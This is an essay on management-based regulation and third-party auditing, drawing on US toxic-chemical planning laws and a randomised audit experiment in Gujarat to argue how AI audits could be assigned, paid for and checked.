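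Lawyers call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe it as directing organisations to plan towards a public goal while letting them decide how to reach it. The GDPR's impact assessments and the AI Act's risk management duties work in much the same way.

### American plants that had to write plans

During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws of this kind for toxic chemicals. Plants had to track their use of certain chemicals and identify ways to use and release less. The laws did not limit releases or require particular equipment, so a plant could write its plan and then change nothing.

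Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants and compared those required to plan with those that were not. The plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to practise source reduction, which means using or creating less of a chemical instead of treating the waste.

Coglianese and Nash report Bennear's estimate that plants under these laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere. They give no starting level or period, so readers cannot convert the figure to a percentage or tell whether the effect lasted. It could well have faded, since people looking for savings usually find the cheapest ones first.

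The comparison needed care because the states differed before the laws took effect. Speir, in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book on these policies, points out that releases were already lower in the states that adopted planning laws, and thinks this undermines the claim that the laws caused the decline. It is a good reason to distrust a simple comparison of levels. Bennear compared changes instead:

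effect of the law = change at plants with the duty − change at plants without it.

Suppose average releases fall from 100,000 to 70,000 pounds in states with a planning law, and from 150,000 to 140,000 pounds elsewhere. The final levels differ by 70,000 pounds, but 50,000 of that difference existed before the law. Comparing the changes gives an estimated effect of 20,000 pounds. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. If the states that adopted planning laws were also getting stricter in other ways, the estimate would include some of the resulting reductions.

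Another doubt concerns the data. Plants estimate and report their own releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and they have to report a chemical only above certain thresholds. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds of a chemical used in a year, a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting. Its releases then disappear from the database even though they have hardly changed. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research that included Bennear's study, state that this could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts, which had a planning law. It would inflate Bennear's estimate only if plants with the duty dropped below the thresholds more often than other plants did. The additional source reduction suggests that at least part of the improvement was real, though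 plants reported that themselves too.

Other programmes that relied on better management had weaker results. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998, but they had made many of their improvements before it began. In a survey of some 3,200 manufacturing sites, managers whose customers required them to have an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers without such a system, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. Speir notes that a site's own managers control energy use, recycling and spills, whereas large cuts in air and water pollution usually need investment that head office must approve. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and a co-author conclude with similar caution that flexible rules can work, but that results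 vary and the gains may be too small to justify wider use.

Planning also takes time. One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise estimated that managers spent close to 100,000 hours a year on the paperwork for one American rule on chemical accidents.

These findings suggest that written AI assessments are most likely to help when the safeguards also benefit the company. A chemical plant that wastes less solvent also buys less, so its plan can pay for itself. Some AI safeguards have similar benefits, such as the logging software that the AI start-up wanted for debugging anyway. A company that finds its most profitable feature harms teenagers has no such incentive to change it, and a duty to write down the finding may not be enough to make it act.

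### How Gujarat's plants chose their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had impressive safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

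*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that nobody involved trusted the results of the pollution audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Companies then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was not following up on them.

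### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly selected about half for the new system, which had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
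- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements:** staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

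Auditors knew that some plants would be measured again, but not which ones. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that invented its readings at 15 plants would have had about a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) that none of them would be revisited.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

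### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the small particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. For most plants, auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
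| Particulate readings in the same band, according to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Honest results can cluster just under a limit, because plants may clean up only as much as the law requires. The repeat measurements ruled out this explanation because they showed no similar cluster. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because making up an ordinary passing result cost less than measuring an excellent one.

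The new system, in which audit firms were assigned to plants at random, received a flat fee and faced repeat measurements, reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer passes under the new one. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by honest firms joining the new system while dishonest ones stayed in the old one.

Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated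 difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many of them started far above the limits. For one common measure of water pollution, the average repeat reading at plants without further treatment of their waste water was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams, bringing the average to 148.

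Those plants also risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded one by up to 50%. Better audits changed the behaviour of the plants that expected the regulator to act on the results.

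Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some cleanup costs. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid and introduced repeat measurements at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The new fee was also nearly twice what plants usually paid, so part of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to do the work.

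The bonuses began a year later, which gives some evidence about their effect. Auditors' readings under the new system rose sharply then, while those under the old system did not. This fits the idea that bonuses made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so another change at the same time may have caused the rise.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the package depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will attract customers even if someone occasionally checks its work. If nobody checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent readings. A government that copies only the cheapest part should not expect the same result.

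Under the old system, auditors already risked losing their certification for a false report, yet they still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as compliant. The experiment did not test signatures separately, but it suggests that a penalty does little to deter false statements unless someone is likely to discover them.

### From chimneys to AI systems

Gujarat's auditors measured particulates in the boiler chimney, in milligrams per cubic metre, against a limit of 150. Another team could repeat the measurement at the same chimney with the same method. Many AI harms have no agreed unit, limit or place of measurement. A chatbot's bad advice may depend on the user's age, the language, the earlier conversation and recent software updates, and the harm may happen months later in someone's home.

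Checking an AI audit is harder than measuring smoke, even when testers can count the harm. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions and reports that 2% of the answers are dangerous. A second tester asks 1,000 questions and finds 5%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so something differs between the two tests. But the auditor may be honest, because the second tester may have asked harder questions, judged the answers more strictly or received a newer version of the chatbot.

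An authority could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring auditors to keep their questions, the answers, the scoring rules and an exact copy or version number of the system. A second tester could then check the auditor's honesty by repeating a random fifth of the audit, as the engineering colleges did. The tester could also add new questions to see whether the original ones were too easy or covered too little.

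Some AI systems are already close to the Gujarat conditions. Facial recognition has a false alert rate at a given threshold, and hiring software has a selection rate for each group. Harms such as manipulation or the gradual loss of a professional's skills are much further from those conditions, and planning duties may be more useful for them. Stavins and Miller describe a model in which such duties are most likely to be cost-effective when companies differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure, its extent is uncertain and a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules. Much of AI fits this description. But if nobody can measure a risk, it is hard to tell whether a plan reduced it.

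### Who should choose, pay and check AI auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audits in fields from food safety to finance, including the Gujarat experiment, and made proposals for AI audits. They want auditors to have guaranteed access to systems and data. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay it. An oversight board would set rules for auditors and discipline those who broke them. A register would hold the audit results, at least in summary.

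Gujarat's old system already had several of these features and still produced false reports.

| Proposal for AI | Gujarat's old system | What the experiment added |
|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors | Three visits a year, with sampling | Nothing |
| Accreditation | Required, with renewal every two years | Nothing |
| Reports to a central body | Required every year | Nothing |
| Someone other than the client chooses the auditor | No | Random assignment |
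| A central fund pays | No | A flat fee |
| Someone checks the auditors | Rarely in practice | Repeat measurements, then bonuses |

Access and accreditation are still useful. The colleges could not have repeated a measurement without entering the plant, and their readings would have been of little use if every auditor had used a different method. AI auditing often lacks both access and a common method. In 2022, Raji and colleagues considered poor access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They cited companies' threats of legal action against researchers and a review of the hiring vendor HireVue that covered documents for only one assessment. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have much better access, but they have it by agreement with those companies.

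To protect trade secrets, Raji and colleagues suggest giving auditors controlled access, as in American government tests of facial recognition, where a custom interface protects the companies' models. They also want auditors to ask narrow questions. An auditor can investigate whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, but will struggle to determine whether it is "biased".

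The research that Raji and colleagues reviewed strongly supports training and accrediting auditors, but the evidence for state licences is mixed. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But several studies of stricter licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers found no clear improvement in quality. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence, both because of this evidence and because licensing could leave too few auditors.

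The proposed oversight board is the closest match to Gujarat's repeat measurements. It is modeled on the board that the United States created, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to supervise the auditors of public companies. In one study, auditors that the US board could inspect did better work than those it could not. An AI board would need to rerun some tests as well as read the auditors' files, because an auditor that invents its results can also invent the notes that support them.

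Manheim, Martin and colleagues, who had argued against letting industry write the standards for AI audits, propose a permanent board to develop those standards and update them as the technology changes. Such a board could provide an agreed way to measure harm, which the Gujarat researchers already had for air pollution. AI needs such a board more than air pollution does, because a fixed test becomes easier to pass once developers have trained their models on similar questions. But agreed methods did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so a board that only wrote standards would leave the conflict of interest in place.

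Randomly assigning auditors to the largest AI developers would be difficult. There are few such developers and few qualified auditors, and an auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Raji and colleagues describe a risk of repeated contact, citing an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. A fixed term of several years, with payment from a common fund and occasional repeat tests by someone else, would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tried it on AI.

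Hiring software would be better suited to a proper trial, because there are many employers and an agreed formula. A city could randomly assign auditors to half of the employers that have to publish bias audits, pay the auditors from a common fund, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results from the original applicant records. It could then compare the two groups' errors and how many employers in each group changed their software after a bad result.
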